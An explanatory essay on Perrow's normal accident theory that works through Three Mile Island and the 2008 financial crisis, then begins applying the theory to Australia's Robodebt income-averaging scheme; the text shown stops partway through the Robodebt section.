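# Were Robodebt, Horizon and the Dutch childcare benefits affair normal accidents?

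## What a normal accident is, and the case that defined it: Three Mile Island

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organisations, developed it after the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in full in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow looked at how the parts of a system connect, whereas earlier investigators had mostly looked for a broken part or a careless operator.

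He wrote mainly about reactors, chemical plants, ships and aircraft. Three later scandals raise the question of whether his theory also covers public bodies that rely on software to deal with ordinary people. From 2015, an Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt averaged people's yearly income over fortnights, a method with no basis in law, and demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of them. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches for theft and false accounting, based on shortfalls in Horizon, an accounting system whose faults could produce a shortfall when no money was missing. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefits, often in full and over small paperwork errors.

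Perrow's theory is a well-developed account of what it could mean to say that "the system failed" in all three cases. It matters whether the theory fits them. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow concludes that society should abandon, shrink or completely redesign the most dangerous systems of this kind, because trying harder will not make them safe. But if officials could have stopped the harm and did not, the theory would give them an excuse.

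### Two properties of systems

Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people build or run is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all go wrong, so people add backups, buffers and alarms. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer or trainer foresaw, get past these safeguards and confuse the operators. If one failure also leads directly to the next, the trouble spreads before anyone has worked out what it is. Perrow calls the result a normal accident or, equally often, a system accident. By "normal" he means that the accident is built into the system, not that it happens often. He points out that dying is also normal, although each of us does it only once.

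*Normal Accidents* opens with an everyday example, which Psych Safety's page on the book retells. A woman is due at a job interview. Her coffee pot breaks, she locks her car keys in, she cannot borrow her neighbour's car because its generator has failed, and a strike has stopped the buses. Each failure was trivial and had a fallback, but the fallbacks failed too, and no single failure satisfactorily explains why she missed the interview.

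Two properties make a system prone to this. The first, which Perrow calls interactive complexity, is that one component can affect others "outside the normal production sequence" (quoted from his book in HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*), in ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. He calls the opposite linear. His list of features of complex systems includes parts that sit close together, subsystems that interlock, controls that affect each other, and processes that nobody fully understands. Three more features on the list need explanation.

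- Common-mode connections, where one component serves several purposes. A household that runs its freezer and its burglar alarm off one fuse has such a connection: a fault in the freezer also kills the alarm, though nobody thinks of the two as related.
- Feedback loops. Two people shower off the same small boiler. One turns up the hot water, the other's runs cold and she turns up hers, and now the first is cold again.
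- Indirect information. The light on many ovens shows only that somebody has switched the oven on. The cook takes it to mean that the oven is hot, and will go on doing so after the heating element has burnt out.

Complexity is a matter of degree, and small differences matter. Even in the systems that worry Perrow, perhaps 90 per cent of interactions are linear, compared with perhaps 99 per cent in other systems.

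The other property is tight coupling, by which Perrow means that there is no "slack or buffer or give" between two items. He lists its characteristics, as he does for the first property.

- No delays are possible. A soufflé has to go to the table when it is ready.
- The sequence never varies. A student must pass introductory chemistry before advanced chemistry, whereas it hardly matters in which order she takes her unrelated electives.
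- Only one method reaches the goal. A house with one door and one key offers one way in.
- There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff, as with a traveller who has half an hour between flights.

Designers of a tightly coupled system must plan backups in advance and build them in, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can improvise. For example, a university that loses a teacher can find a substitute, and a dean can retract a bad decision or delay it for a month.

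The university is also Perrow's example of a system that is complex without being tightly coupled. Unexpected interactions happen there all the time, and people tend to value them. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex. Engineers understand how it fails, but once one part gives way, nothing can isolate the failure. Only systems with both properties produce normal accidents, and a system can gain or lose either one. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once narrow routes and separation rules kept aircraft apart, and the jet engine is simpler, in Perrow's sense, than the piston engine it replaced.

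Perrow thought the combination also gave managers a problem they could not solve without redesigning the system. Tight coupling requires central control, because processes run fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity requires decentralised control, because only the operators close to the process have a chance of understanding a strange interaction between small faults. He found that managers of risky systems usually favoured central control.

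### What Perrow counts as an accident

Perrow uses "accident" more narrowly than people ordinarily do, to mean an unintended event that damages people or things and thereby disrupts the system's output. He divides a plant into four levels: parts, such as a valve; units, such as a steam generator; subsystems, such as a whole cooling loop; and the system itself. He calls an event an incident if the damage stays within a part or a unit, and an accident if it reaches a subsystem or the entire plant.

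Perrow's definition leaves out a great deal of harm. He counts future generations among the possible victims of an accident, since toxic chemicals and radiation can reach them, but excludes "run-of-the-mill pollution" from plants that are working normally. A reviewer of *Normal Accidents* notes that the book leaves out greenhouse gases and combustion fumes from fossil fuels because their effects are diffuse and happen by design. The same exclusion matters for public administration, because an office that issues wrong decisions on schedule does harm through its output without any interruption to its work.

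Perrow divides accidents proper into component failure accidents and system accidents. A component failure accident may involve several failures, but they follow one another in a sequence that an engineer could have foreseen. A system accident involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both kinds begin with some part going wrong, so the trigger alone can't distinguish them. Component failure accidents are far more common and, in Perrow's view, preventable. American nuclear plants at the time filed about 3,000 reports of significant events a year. Perrow estimates that roughly 90 per cent were incidents and that perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the remaining accidents were system accidents. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them minor.

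A complex and tightly coupled plant can also have a component failure accident. Perrow's example is the Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit, where a safety committee had insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet, which never appeared on the blueprints. The liquid sodium coolant tore one piece loose and carried it to a spot where it blocked the flow, and part of the core melted. The accident began with a safety device, which fits Perrow's general argument about the hazards of added safeguards, but he still attributed it to a badly fastened and badly documented component.

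In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow also describes the "quintessential" system accident, which happens without any pressure to produce more or faster and in which "no one did anything seriously wrong", whether designer, manager or operator. Few real disasters fit this description, and he later refused to apply the label to several famous ones. In 1981 he had used a separate category, the "calculated risk" accident, for cases in which somebody knew of the danger and chose to accept it. He conceded that the category was messy, because owners avoid admitting that they made such a calculation.

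### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island had two loops of water. The primary loop carried heat away from the core at a pressure high enough to keep the water liquid. In the steam generators, the heat passed to a secondary loop, whose water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, normally part water and part steam, was connected to the primary loop and cushioned it against sudden changes in pressure.

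Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the secondary loop stopped. They probably stopped because a leak of perhaps a cupful of water in the equipment that purified the feedwater sent a false signal to the controls. One operator testified that trouble with that equipment had tripped the plant twice before.

Emergency pumps came on at once, as they should have, but two closed valves blocked the water. Staff had shut the valves for a routine test two days earlier, and according to Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), nobody had reopened them. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown that the valves were closed. An operator saw that the pumps were running but did not notice that no water was getting through.

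The primary loop could no longer shed its heat, so its pressure climbed. A relief valve on the pressurizer opened to reduce the pressure, and eight seconds after the first pump had stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. Radioactive decay still produced about 6 per cent as much heat as before, which the cooling water had to carry away. At thirteen seconds the pressure had fallen far enough that the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open, as valves of this type had done at least eleven times at other plants.

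The remaining failure involved an indicator lamp that the plant had fitted in the control room after an earlier malfunction of the same valve. To save money, the plant had installed a lamp that showed only whether the valve had received the signal to open or close, not its actual position. The lamp showed that the signal to close had gone out, so the operators concluded that the valve was shut. It was still open, and reactor coolant was pouring out through it.

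All this took less than a minute. The operators then faced readings that seemed to contradict each other. Pressure in the reactor was falling, which suggested a leak, but the water level in the pressurizer was rising, which suggested too much water. In their experience, pressure and water level rose and fell together. The plant had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer. That reading was misleading because, as pressure dropped, water in the core began turning to steam, which pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer.

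Two minutes in, high-pressure pumps started automatically and forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor, which was the right remedy. But the operators had been trained to fear "going solid", when the pressurizer fills with water and loses its cushion of steam, so that a shock could burst the pipes. They saw the water level rising and followed their training. Within about two and a half minutes they had shut off one pump and throttled the other to less than a tenth of the original flow. If they had left both pumps running, the incident would have been only a minor problem for the plant's owner, the utility Metropolitan Edison.

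Training also helps explain this. The industry prepared its operators for "design-based accidents", in which one thing fails and a known backup takes over. It did not simulate several failures at once, since the possible combinations are almost endless. So the crew kept interpreting what they saw as familiar, single faults. One supervisor said afterwards that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about." The pipe below the relief valve was hot, which was normally a clear sign that the valve was open, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the pipe was always hot. A pressure spike looked like an instrument fault, and many instruments were faulty. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported later in 1979, found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes and that the operators had no way to silence the unimportant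 ones. A shift supervisor testified to the Commission that at least 52 alarms were lit in the control room on any ordinary day. The computer that logged events fell an hour and a half behind.

The operators had little time to think. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in other makers' reactors, according to Perrow. Steam bubbles began to form in the core after five and a half minutes. At eight minutes someone found the closed emergency valves and opened them, but they were no longer the main problem. The relief valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and about a third of the reactor's coolant, some 32,000 gallons, had escaped by the time someone closed the backup valve beneath it. Perrow credits the insight of a new arrival who had not spent the night interpreting events as the crew had. By then the core was badly damaged, and more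 than half of it melted.

Perrow calls the process "negative synergy". He writes that in a complex and tightly coupled system, "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand."

### Where Perrow put post offices and welfare agencies

Perrow used the two properties as the axes of a chart and placed about two dozen kinds of organisation and technology on it. The selection below includes those most relevant here.

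| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | dams; rail transport; continuous processing, such as drugs and bread | nuclear plants; chemical plants; aircraft; space missions; military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | assembly lines; most manufacturing; trade schools; single-goal agencies (motor vehicles, post office) | universities; research and development firms; multi-goal agencies (welfare, the US energy department, the US budget office) |

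Normal accidents belong in the upper right-hand cell of the chart. A post office is in the opposite corner, where failures are easy to see and stop. A welfare agency is complex like a reactor, because its several goals interfere with one another, but it has time and alternatives when something goes wrong. Read literally, the chart rules out a normal accident at the Post Office and makes one at a benefits agency unlikely.

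Perrow's chart does not settle how to classify the agencies in these three cases, because it describes American agencies of the early 1980s. By "post office" he meant an organisation that moves letters, whereas Horizon was a computer network that kept the accounts of thousands of shops. The welfare agency he had in mind had not yet handed its decisions to software. Air traffic control moved towards loose coupling when its designers added slack, and an agency could move towards tight coupling if it removed the clerk who used to look at a file before a letter went out. Perrow's later encyclopedia article lists software failures among the possible additions to the risky class. Finding out whether automation tightened the coupling in a given agency requires examining that agency.

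The placements are also less certain than the drawing suggests. In a footnote to the book, Perrow concedes that he may have inferred a system's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents, which would make the chart circular. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) quote the footnote in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They add that nuclear weapons and airliners, in the dangerous cell, have excellent safety records, while mining and oil refining, which they count under manufacturing, have bad ones. Part of this criticism fails, because Perrow never claimed that linear systems are safe and expected them to have many preventable accidents. Their other objection, that Perrow assigns a whole industry to one spot though engineers can give two plants in the same industry quite different degrees of coupling, is harder to answer.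 Classifying a public agency's scheme therefore means examining how that particular scheme handled errors, appeals and delays, and giving very little weight to where the chart places post offices.

Another difficulty is deciding where the system ends. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, a conceptual paper on the theory, argues that an analyst can often draw the system boundary so that a normal accident did occur, or so that it did not. An accounting program alone may well belong in a different cell from a system that also includes the company relying on it, the company's lawyers and the courts.

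### Five questions, and the answers for Three Mile Island

The following questions are a working test based on Perrow's definitions, though he never drew up a checklist himself. An event is a normal accident in the full sense only if the answer to every question is yes.

1. Was the harm an unintended breakdown?
2. Did several failures interact?
3. Were those in charge unable to understand it at the time?
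4. Was there no slack to stop it?
5. Would it have happened even if everyone had tried hard to prevent it?

Three Mile Island clearly meets the first criterion. Nobody wanted the core to melt, and the reactor stopped producing electricity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls it the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

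Several failures interacted, and Perrow maintains that the crew would have handled any one of them easily. He counts four, which may be too many. The closed emergency valves added to the confusion, but he acknowledges in the 1981 article that people who studied the accident did not think them an important cause. The damage came chiefly from the stuck valve, the uninformative lamp and training that misled the crew. Those three still interacted in a way that nobody in the control room had foreseen.

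The operators in the control room clearly could not understand the accident, and the manufacturer's own experts on site found it "mysterious" as well. Yet others in the industry had already understood the mechanism. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had met the same stuck valve and rising pressurizer level, and had cut back the same pumps. They escaped serious consequences because the reactor was running at about 9 per cent of its capacity. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote memos urging clear new instructions to every plant. One memo circulated within the company for months until a manager, asked about it at the water cooler, said something to the effect that there was no problem. An engineer at another utility had also described the mechanism in a report that reached both the regulator and the manufacturer. Perrow does not think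 anyone culpably ignored these warnings, since the industry produced thousands of reports a year and the right one could be picked out only in hindsight. He argues instead that each plant was tightly coupled inside but only loosely connected to the rest of the industry, and that "loose coupling muffles warnings," a lesson he extends beyond reactors. Whether the accident was incomprehensible therefore depends on whether the system is taken to be the plant or the whole industry.

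Whether Three Mile Island lacked slack is less clear than Perrow's account suggests. The operators made the decisive choice, to cut back the pumps, within the first five minutes, and one member of the President's Commission remarked that they had to make it before they could know it was wrong. Yet the leak ran for more than two hours, and closing one backup valve at any point in that time would have stopped it. The Commission itself describes the accident as slowly developing. The crew had more time than the fast start suggests, but for most of the night they didn't understand what was happening.

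The hardest question to settle is whether greater effort would have prevented the accident. The President's Commission and Perrow both called an accident of this kind inevitable, but for incompatible reasons. The Commission listed deficient training, confusing procedures, a poor control room and lessons that never reached the operators, and was convinced that "given all the above deficiencies" such an accident was eventually inevitable. Deficiencies can be corrected, so on this view a well-run industry might have avoided the accident. Perrow thought such corrections would help prevent ordinary accidents but not normal ones. His best evidence came after the accident, when the manufacturer issued new instructions to keep the pumps running. These proved dangerous when another plant followed them some months later, and the instructions were changed back to something close to the old ones. Hopkins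 (2001) reopened the dispute two decades later in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, which set a rival approach beside Perrow's technological one.

The dispute is awkward for Perrow because Three Mile Island is not a pure example of a normal accident. He grants that people at every level of the company "did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents". His "more alarming possibility", that an accident would eventually have come even if they had, is a claim about a hypothetical plant. Researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, have replied that some organisations do try very hard and do avoid accidents for long periods. Leveson and colleagues doubt that this refutes Perrow, because they find that these operations have plenty of slack. A clean record also cannot disprove his theory, since an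 accident may still come. The breakdown, the interaction and the confusion in the control room at Three Mile Island are well documented, but the claim that the accident was inevitable rests on Perrow's argument about plants of this type.

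## The 2008 financial crisis, which Perrow said was not an accident

In 2007, an unusually large number of Americans with subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit histories, began to default. By the end of 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, the US government had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to rescuing other firms, and the crisis had reached Europe, Japan and Latin America. The initial problem was small by comparison. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown* points out that subprime loans were a fraction of American mortgage lending, which was a fraction of American credit, which was a fraction of credit worldwide.

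Perrow devised his theory to explain small failures with enormous consequences, and in *Accidents, Normal* he listed banking and finance among the systems it covers. Several sociologists of organisations therefore called the 2008 crisis a normal accident. *Markets on Trial* (2010), a collection edited by Lounsbury and Hirsch, has a section on the idea, but Perrow rejected the idea in his own chapter of the book.

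Perrow said the 2008 financial crisis was not an accident because key people had known what they were doing. Officials or managers also made deliberate choices in Robodebt, Horizon and the Dutch affair. If any deliberate choice disqualified a disaster from being a normal accident, all three would be ruled out without further analysis.

### The case for calling it a normal accident

In *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009*, Guillén and Suárez (2010) argue that American finance became more complex and more tightly coupled from the late 1990s. Low interest rates had squeezed the margin between the interest banks paid and the interest they charged, so financial firms looked for profit from fees on new products and from bets made with borrowed money. In 2007 financial firms earned 41 per cent of US corporate profits while accounting for about 15 per cent of economic activity.

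Two products raised complexity the most. To make a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, a bank pooled mortgages or other debts and sold investors claims on the income, divided into slices with different degrees of risk. Banks also made CDOs out of other CDOs. After several rounds of this, many of the institutions that held them did not fully understand what they owned. The second product, the credit default swap, resembles insurance on a loan or bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. Unlike with ordinary insurance, the buyer does not have to own the debt, and the seller does not have to be a regulated insurer or keep enough capital to cover the losses. By December 2007 there were $3–4 trillion of CDOs and $35–45 trillion of swaps outstanding.

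To price a CDO, a bank had to estimate how many of the underlying loans would fail, and especially how many would fail together. Nobody had good data on this, because there had been no devastating mortgage crisis to learn from and many of the borrowers were new. From about 2000, Wall Street used a formula called the Gaussian copula, which inferred the risk of loans failing together from the prices of credit default swaps and so assumed that the market had priced that risk correctly. In Perrow's terms this comes close to a common-mode connection, because one wrong assumption could distort valuations at many firms at once.

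The organisations had also become harder to understand. Mathematicians designed the products while managers decided how many billions to put into them, often in London divisions far from head office. Guillén and Suárez conclude that nobody had a coherent view of everything their own firm was doing.

They attribute the tight coupling mainly to leverage and to the way firms traded the new products. Leverage is the use of borrowed money to enlarge an investment. A firm with $30 of assets for every $1 of its own money loses all of its own money if the assets fall in value by about 3.3 per cent. Firms tailored the new products to particular buyers and sold them privately. Without a central market, a holder who wanted to sell might find no buyer and no price.

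Four decisions in Washington stand out in their account. The last column applies Perrow's two properties to each.

| Year | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | The Federal Reserve let banks hold smaller reserves if they used credit derivatives to limit their risks | less slack |
| 1999 | Congress repealed the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, so that banks, securities firms and insurers could compete in each other's business | more complexity |
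| 2000 | The Commodity Futures Modernization Act put swaps beyond the reach of both agencies that might have supervised them | more complexity, less visible to regulators |
| 2004 | The Securities and Exchange Commission voted to raise the limits on leverage | less slack |

According to Guillén and Suárez, leverage at Lehman, Bear Stearns and Morgan Stanley rose above thirty to one after the 2004 vote. The 1999 law also let a diversified company choose a regulator for each of its businesses. The insurer AIG came under the Office of Thrift Supervision by getting its approval to charter a bank. The office had almost no expertise in credit derivatives, but from 2004 to 2007 it was the only body supervising AIG's London division, whose derivatives portfolio eventually reached $1.5 trillion. Credit default swaps brought AIG down, and Guillén and Suárez put the cost of its rescue at $180 billion.

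In the first half of 2007, the bank HSBC announced losses on subprime loans, the lender New Century filed for bankruptcy, and two Bear Stearns hedge funds lost heavily. Rating agencies then downgraded tens of billions of dollars of securities backed by subprime mortgages. *Pass the trash* (2010) lists banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds among the losers. Most of the holders turned out to be highly leveraged financial institutions, although slicing up the debt was supposed to have spread the risk among many investors. These institutions could not price what they held, so they could not tell which of their counterparts were still solvent. In the summer of 2007, banks largely stopped lending to each other.

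Then the trouble spread to funds that had nothing to do with granting mortgages. Structured investment vehicles borrowed short-term at low rates and lent long-term at higher ones, so they depended on lenders renewing the short-term loans. When the lenders stopped, the vehicles had no other way to pay. Banks cut credit to businesses and households from the autumn of 2007, and the American recession officially began that December. When Lehman failed in September 2008, more than 700,000 counterparties had contracts with it.

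Guillén and Suárez believe the system might have survived the fall in house prices if firms had borrowed less and had traded derivatives through a clearing house or an open market. They would therefore accept a complex financial system with much looser coupling. In *Regulating or redesigning finance?*, Schneiberg and Bartley (2010) also trace systemic crises to complexity and tight coupling, but they consider simplifying the financial products as well.

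This explains well why the damage was so large, but it fits Perrow's theory less closely than it seems to. Guillén and Suárez define a normal accident as a system failing because it is complex and tightly coupled, which leaves out the unforeseen interaction of small failures. Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, stay closer to Perrow by treating the unusually high defaults as a component failure, which set off interactions that neither financiers nor officials were equipped to control. But much of what interacted had not failed in any ordinary sense, because it consisted of financial inventions that mostly did what their inventors wanted. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, one group invented subprime lending, another found ways to lend people their down payments, and others worked out how to turn the mortgages into securities and price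 them.

The coupling was not tight at every scale either. A bank that could not renew its loans could fail within days, but nineteen months passed between HSBC's announcement and Lehman's bankruptcy. The central banks, which were outside the failing firms, had enough slack to pump money into the system. Guillén and Suárez find that American mortgage products did direct and significant damage in very few other countries, so the worldwide downturn was hardly a single cascade. Spain and Dubai, for example, suffered from a collapse in construction, and exporters such as China suffered from the fall in trade.

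### Perrow's reply

In *The meltdown was not an accident*, Perrow (2010) argued that the crisis was caused by the behaviour of "key agents who were aware of the great risks" to which they were exposing their firms, their clients and society. He agreed that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but denied that this had caused the crisis. He said that complexity made it easier for these agents to deceive others, and that complexity and coupling together made the consequences more extensive.

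Perrow also disagreed with other sociologists, who argued that financiers had absorbed the ideologies and habits of their profession and caused the disaster by copying one another, which would make them victims of a shared outlook. He replied that financial elites had crafted those ideologies and changed the rules to serve their own ends, fully aware of the possible harm. At Stanford that April, he presented this argument as an extension of his earlier work on "executive failure". The abstract of the talk, CISAC's *Markets, Information, and the Spreading of Risks* (2010), calls structural and cultural explanations "valuable but incomplete".

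Perrow's evidence was a decade of deregulation, examples of politicians, regulators and firms, and the many warnings before the crash. He called this evidence anecdotal. Two years later, in *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) said the warnings had come from risk assessors inside the firms, government agencies, large investors such as Warren Buffett, thousands of newspaper and magazine articles, and a few hedge funds that were betting on a collapse. He added that Goldman Sachs bet against loans it was selling to its own clients.

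Examples of this kind can show that some people knew, but not how many did or whether they could have stopped the crisis. Other work gives Perrow some support. Levine (2010) examined a series of American financial policies and concluded that the agencies responsible knew what their policies were doing and chose not to change them. Born (2013) reports the official inquiry's finding that the financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis, and that people and committees connected with the sector gave over $1 billion to election campaigns. This spending shows that the industry wanted weaker rules, but a firm that sincerely thought the rules pointless would have lobbied just as hard.

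A more specific example is Freddie Mac, a company that Congress had chartered to support the mortgage market. It relaxed its credit standards between 2002 and 2007. *The financial crisis* recounts from press reports that its chief risk officer, David Andrukonis, sent warning memos to the chief executive, Richard Syron, early in 2004, and that Syron ignored them as the company moved further into subprime lending. Giving such warnings was Andrukonis's job, and Syron could have acted on them.

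There is also evidence against Perrow. Jacobides and Winter (2009), in *Survival of the Reckless*, accept that some people gave emphatic warnings of a housing bubble, but doubt that anyone foresaw the full danger. They say in particular that no observer had identified how much the short-term connections between financial institutions would matter. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, blames illusions, saying that executives trusted their risk models and the rating agencies' top marks. In 2007, when the downgrades had already begun, the International Monetary Fund reported that financial institutions had enough capital and profits to absorb their direct losses.

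Jacobides and Winter note that Richard Fuld, the head of Lehman, is said to have kept his ten million shares until the end and lost about $1 billion, which counts against the idea that he knew what was coming. They reject deliberate risk-taking as the main explanation of the crisis, but concede that this is not easy to prove, since Fuld remained rich and may have lost a gamble he could afford.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. Risk officers, regulators and Goldman's traders could know that the loans were bad, but the normal-accident reading depends on nobody knowing how losses on those loans would spread through the rest of the system. Perrow is persuasive about the loans but much less so about the panic of late 2008. The official inquiry did not resolve the matter either, and Willett (2016) notes that it failed to produce a report that both its Democratic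 and Republican members would sign.

### Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez

Perrow had already said that four of the best-known disasters of the 1980s were not normal accidents. At Bhopal in India, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by his figures. The space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil off Alaska. All four involved complex technology, but *Accidents, Normal* excludes them because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes and the accidents were "clearly avoidable". Perrow later excluded BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the Fukushima nuclear disaster too. Fukushima's operator had admitted that it knew of warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis and chose to ignore them. He wrote that complexity and coupling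 had "aided" such disasters but had not caused them.

"Clearly avoidable" is a difficult standard to apply because almost everything looks avoidable afterwards. *Accidents, Normal* gives an example. Government inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe. Shortly after, it had an accident similar to Bhopal's, and the inspectors returned, called it "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company. Perrow told the story to show how hindsight shapes investigations, but in 2012 he himself used the phrase "an accident waiting to happen" to describe the disasters he was excluding.

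Warnings alone don't separate the excluded cases from Three Mile Island either. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, list warnings before both Three Mile Island and Bhopal, including an earlier leak at Bhopal and an investigative journalist's warning about it. Hopkins argues that Three Mile Island was itself a management failure, readily explained by how information was or wasn't passed on. If every unheeded warning ruled out a normal accident, Three Mile Island, the case from which Perrow built the theory, would not count as one.

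In 1981 Perrow argued that the warnings of a normal accident stand out only in hindsight. By that argument, most of the newspaper articles he cited about 2008 would not rule out a normal accident. But his 1981 article also describes warnings that were clear at the time. The cargo doors of the DC-10 airliner blew open three times, the third time killing everyone on a full aircraft, after repeated warnings about the same part. He suggested that there may have been compelling economic reasons to go on running the risk.

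### What deliberate choice does to the label

Choosing to build a dangerous system does not by itself rule out a normal accident. People choose to build every reactor, and at Three Mile Island the company chose a cheap indicator lamp to save money. Perrow's theory has always included such choices, since *Accidents, Normal* describes elites filling the world with risky systems. In the same article, Perrow welcomes the work of Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal and found that competing group interests had undermined training and kept organisations from learning. Perrow took this as another reason that accidents in such systems are inevitable. Self-interest can therefore help shape a system that later fails in a way nobody expected. This is also how Palmer and Maher can discuss wrongdoing in the design of the financial system and still call its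 collapse a normal accident.

Knowledge held by a few people is not enough either if they have no power over the system. A hedge fund that bet against mortgages understood the danger but could not close Lehman's positions. The case is different when someone who can stop the harm receives the warning and carries on.

Warnings that were received and overridden therefore count against calling a disaster a normal accident, while choices that merely built a complex system do not. A warning counts only if it described the harm that followed, or something close to it, and reached a person or body with the power to prevent it. A memo that somebody misunderstood or lost in a pile, as at Three Mile Island, is evidence that the organisation was muddled, but not that anyone overrode a warning.

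This is less demanding than Perrow's argument about 2008, because it does not require bad faith. Government officials urged Fuld to sell Lehman to avoid bankruptcy, and he resisted. He may have believed to the end that the firm would survive, but the warning had reached him. Courts and inquiries can often establish who received a document and what they did next, but it is much harder to establish what they believed.

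An overridden warning counts against the normal-accident label only if heeding it would have changed the outcome. Had Syron acted on the memos, Freddie Mac would probably have lost less, but other lenders would still have made bad loans and Lehman would still have been highly leveraged. His decision to override them therefore counts heavily against the label for Freddie Mac's own losses, but only slightly against it for the crisis as a whole. Perrow's verdict is most convincing for the years of lending and selling, when people in charge heard specific objections and carried on. It is still plausible that the panic that followed was a normal accident.

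A choice can also move from one side of the rule to the other. When policymakers loosened the limits on leverage in 2004, they were building a structure. If they later learned of the harm it was doing and left it in place, as Levine says the agencies did with their policies, they were overriding a warning. Which side a decision falls on therefore depends on when the people responsible first learned of the harm and what they did then.

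## Robodebt: a known error applied at scale

Robodebt's central calculation was simple. Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but tax records show only what an employer paid over a year or another period the employer stated. Robodebt spread that sum evenly over the fortnights in the period, recalculated the person's benefit for each one, and treated any apparent overpayment as a debt unless the person could disprove it.

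Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, devised it, and the Department of Social Services handled the policy and legislation. In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) includes the full text of her overview of the affair.

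### How averaging created a debt

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight (all sums in Australian dollars) for the first 13 fortnights of a financial year. She then loses her job and claims Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit at the time, for the other 13. She earns nothing while on the benefit and reports this correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over all 26 fortnights.

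| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |

In 2012–13, one of the first years that Robodebt covered, a single person on Newstart could earn $62 a fortnight without losing any benefit. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between $62 and $250, and by 60 cents for each dollar above $250. An income of $1,000 therefore reduced it by

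0.50 × ($250 − $62) + 0.60 × ($1,000 − $250) = $94 + $450 = $544.

The full payment for a single adult without children was about $493 a fortnight in early 2013. She owed nothing, but the averaged figures made her ineligible for any payment, so the government would have asked her to repay all 13 payments, about $6,400, and could have added a 10 per cent penalty. If she had earned $1,000 a fortnight while working, the average would have been $500 and the same formula would have produced a false debt of $244 a fortnight, or $3,172 in all.

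The false debt arises because averaging moves wages from months when she had a job and claimed nothing into months when she was on benefit. Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned the same amount all year, or if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job. But employers only had to specify the financial year. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs. They are especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

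Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year it picked out the roughly 20,000 files that looked most likely to contain an overpayment, and a compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply exact payment details. Under Robodebt, the department dropped most of that work and asked people to go online and explain the discrepancy, sometimes for a job that had ended five years earlier, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

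The system averaged the income of people who did not reply, and it could also average the income of people who replied truthfully. The first letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned. If the woman in the example had truthfully confirmed that she had earned $26,000, the system would have averaged that amount. According to Holmes's overview, nobody warned people of this, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

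### Five years of warnings

A Human Services minute from June 2014 set out the scheme's main features without identifying the law as an obstacle, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Australian lawyers' magazine LSJ. Social Services heard of the idea in October and asked its own lawyers, who advised that the legislation required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

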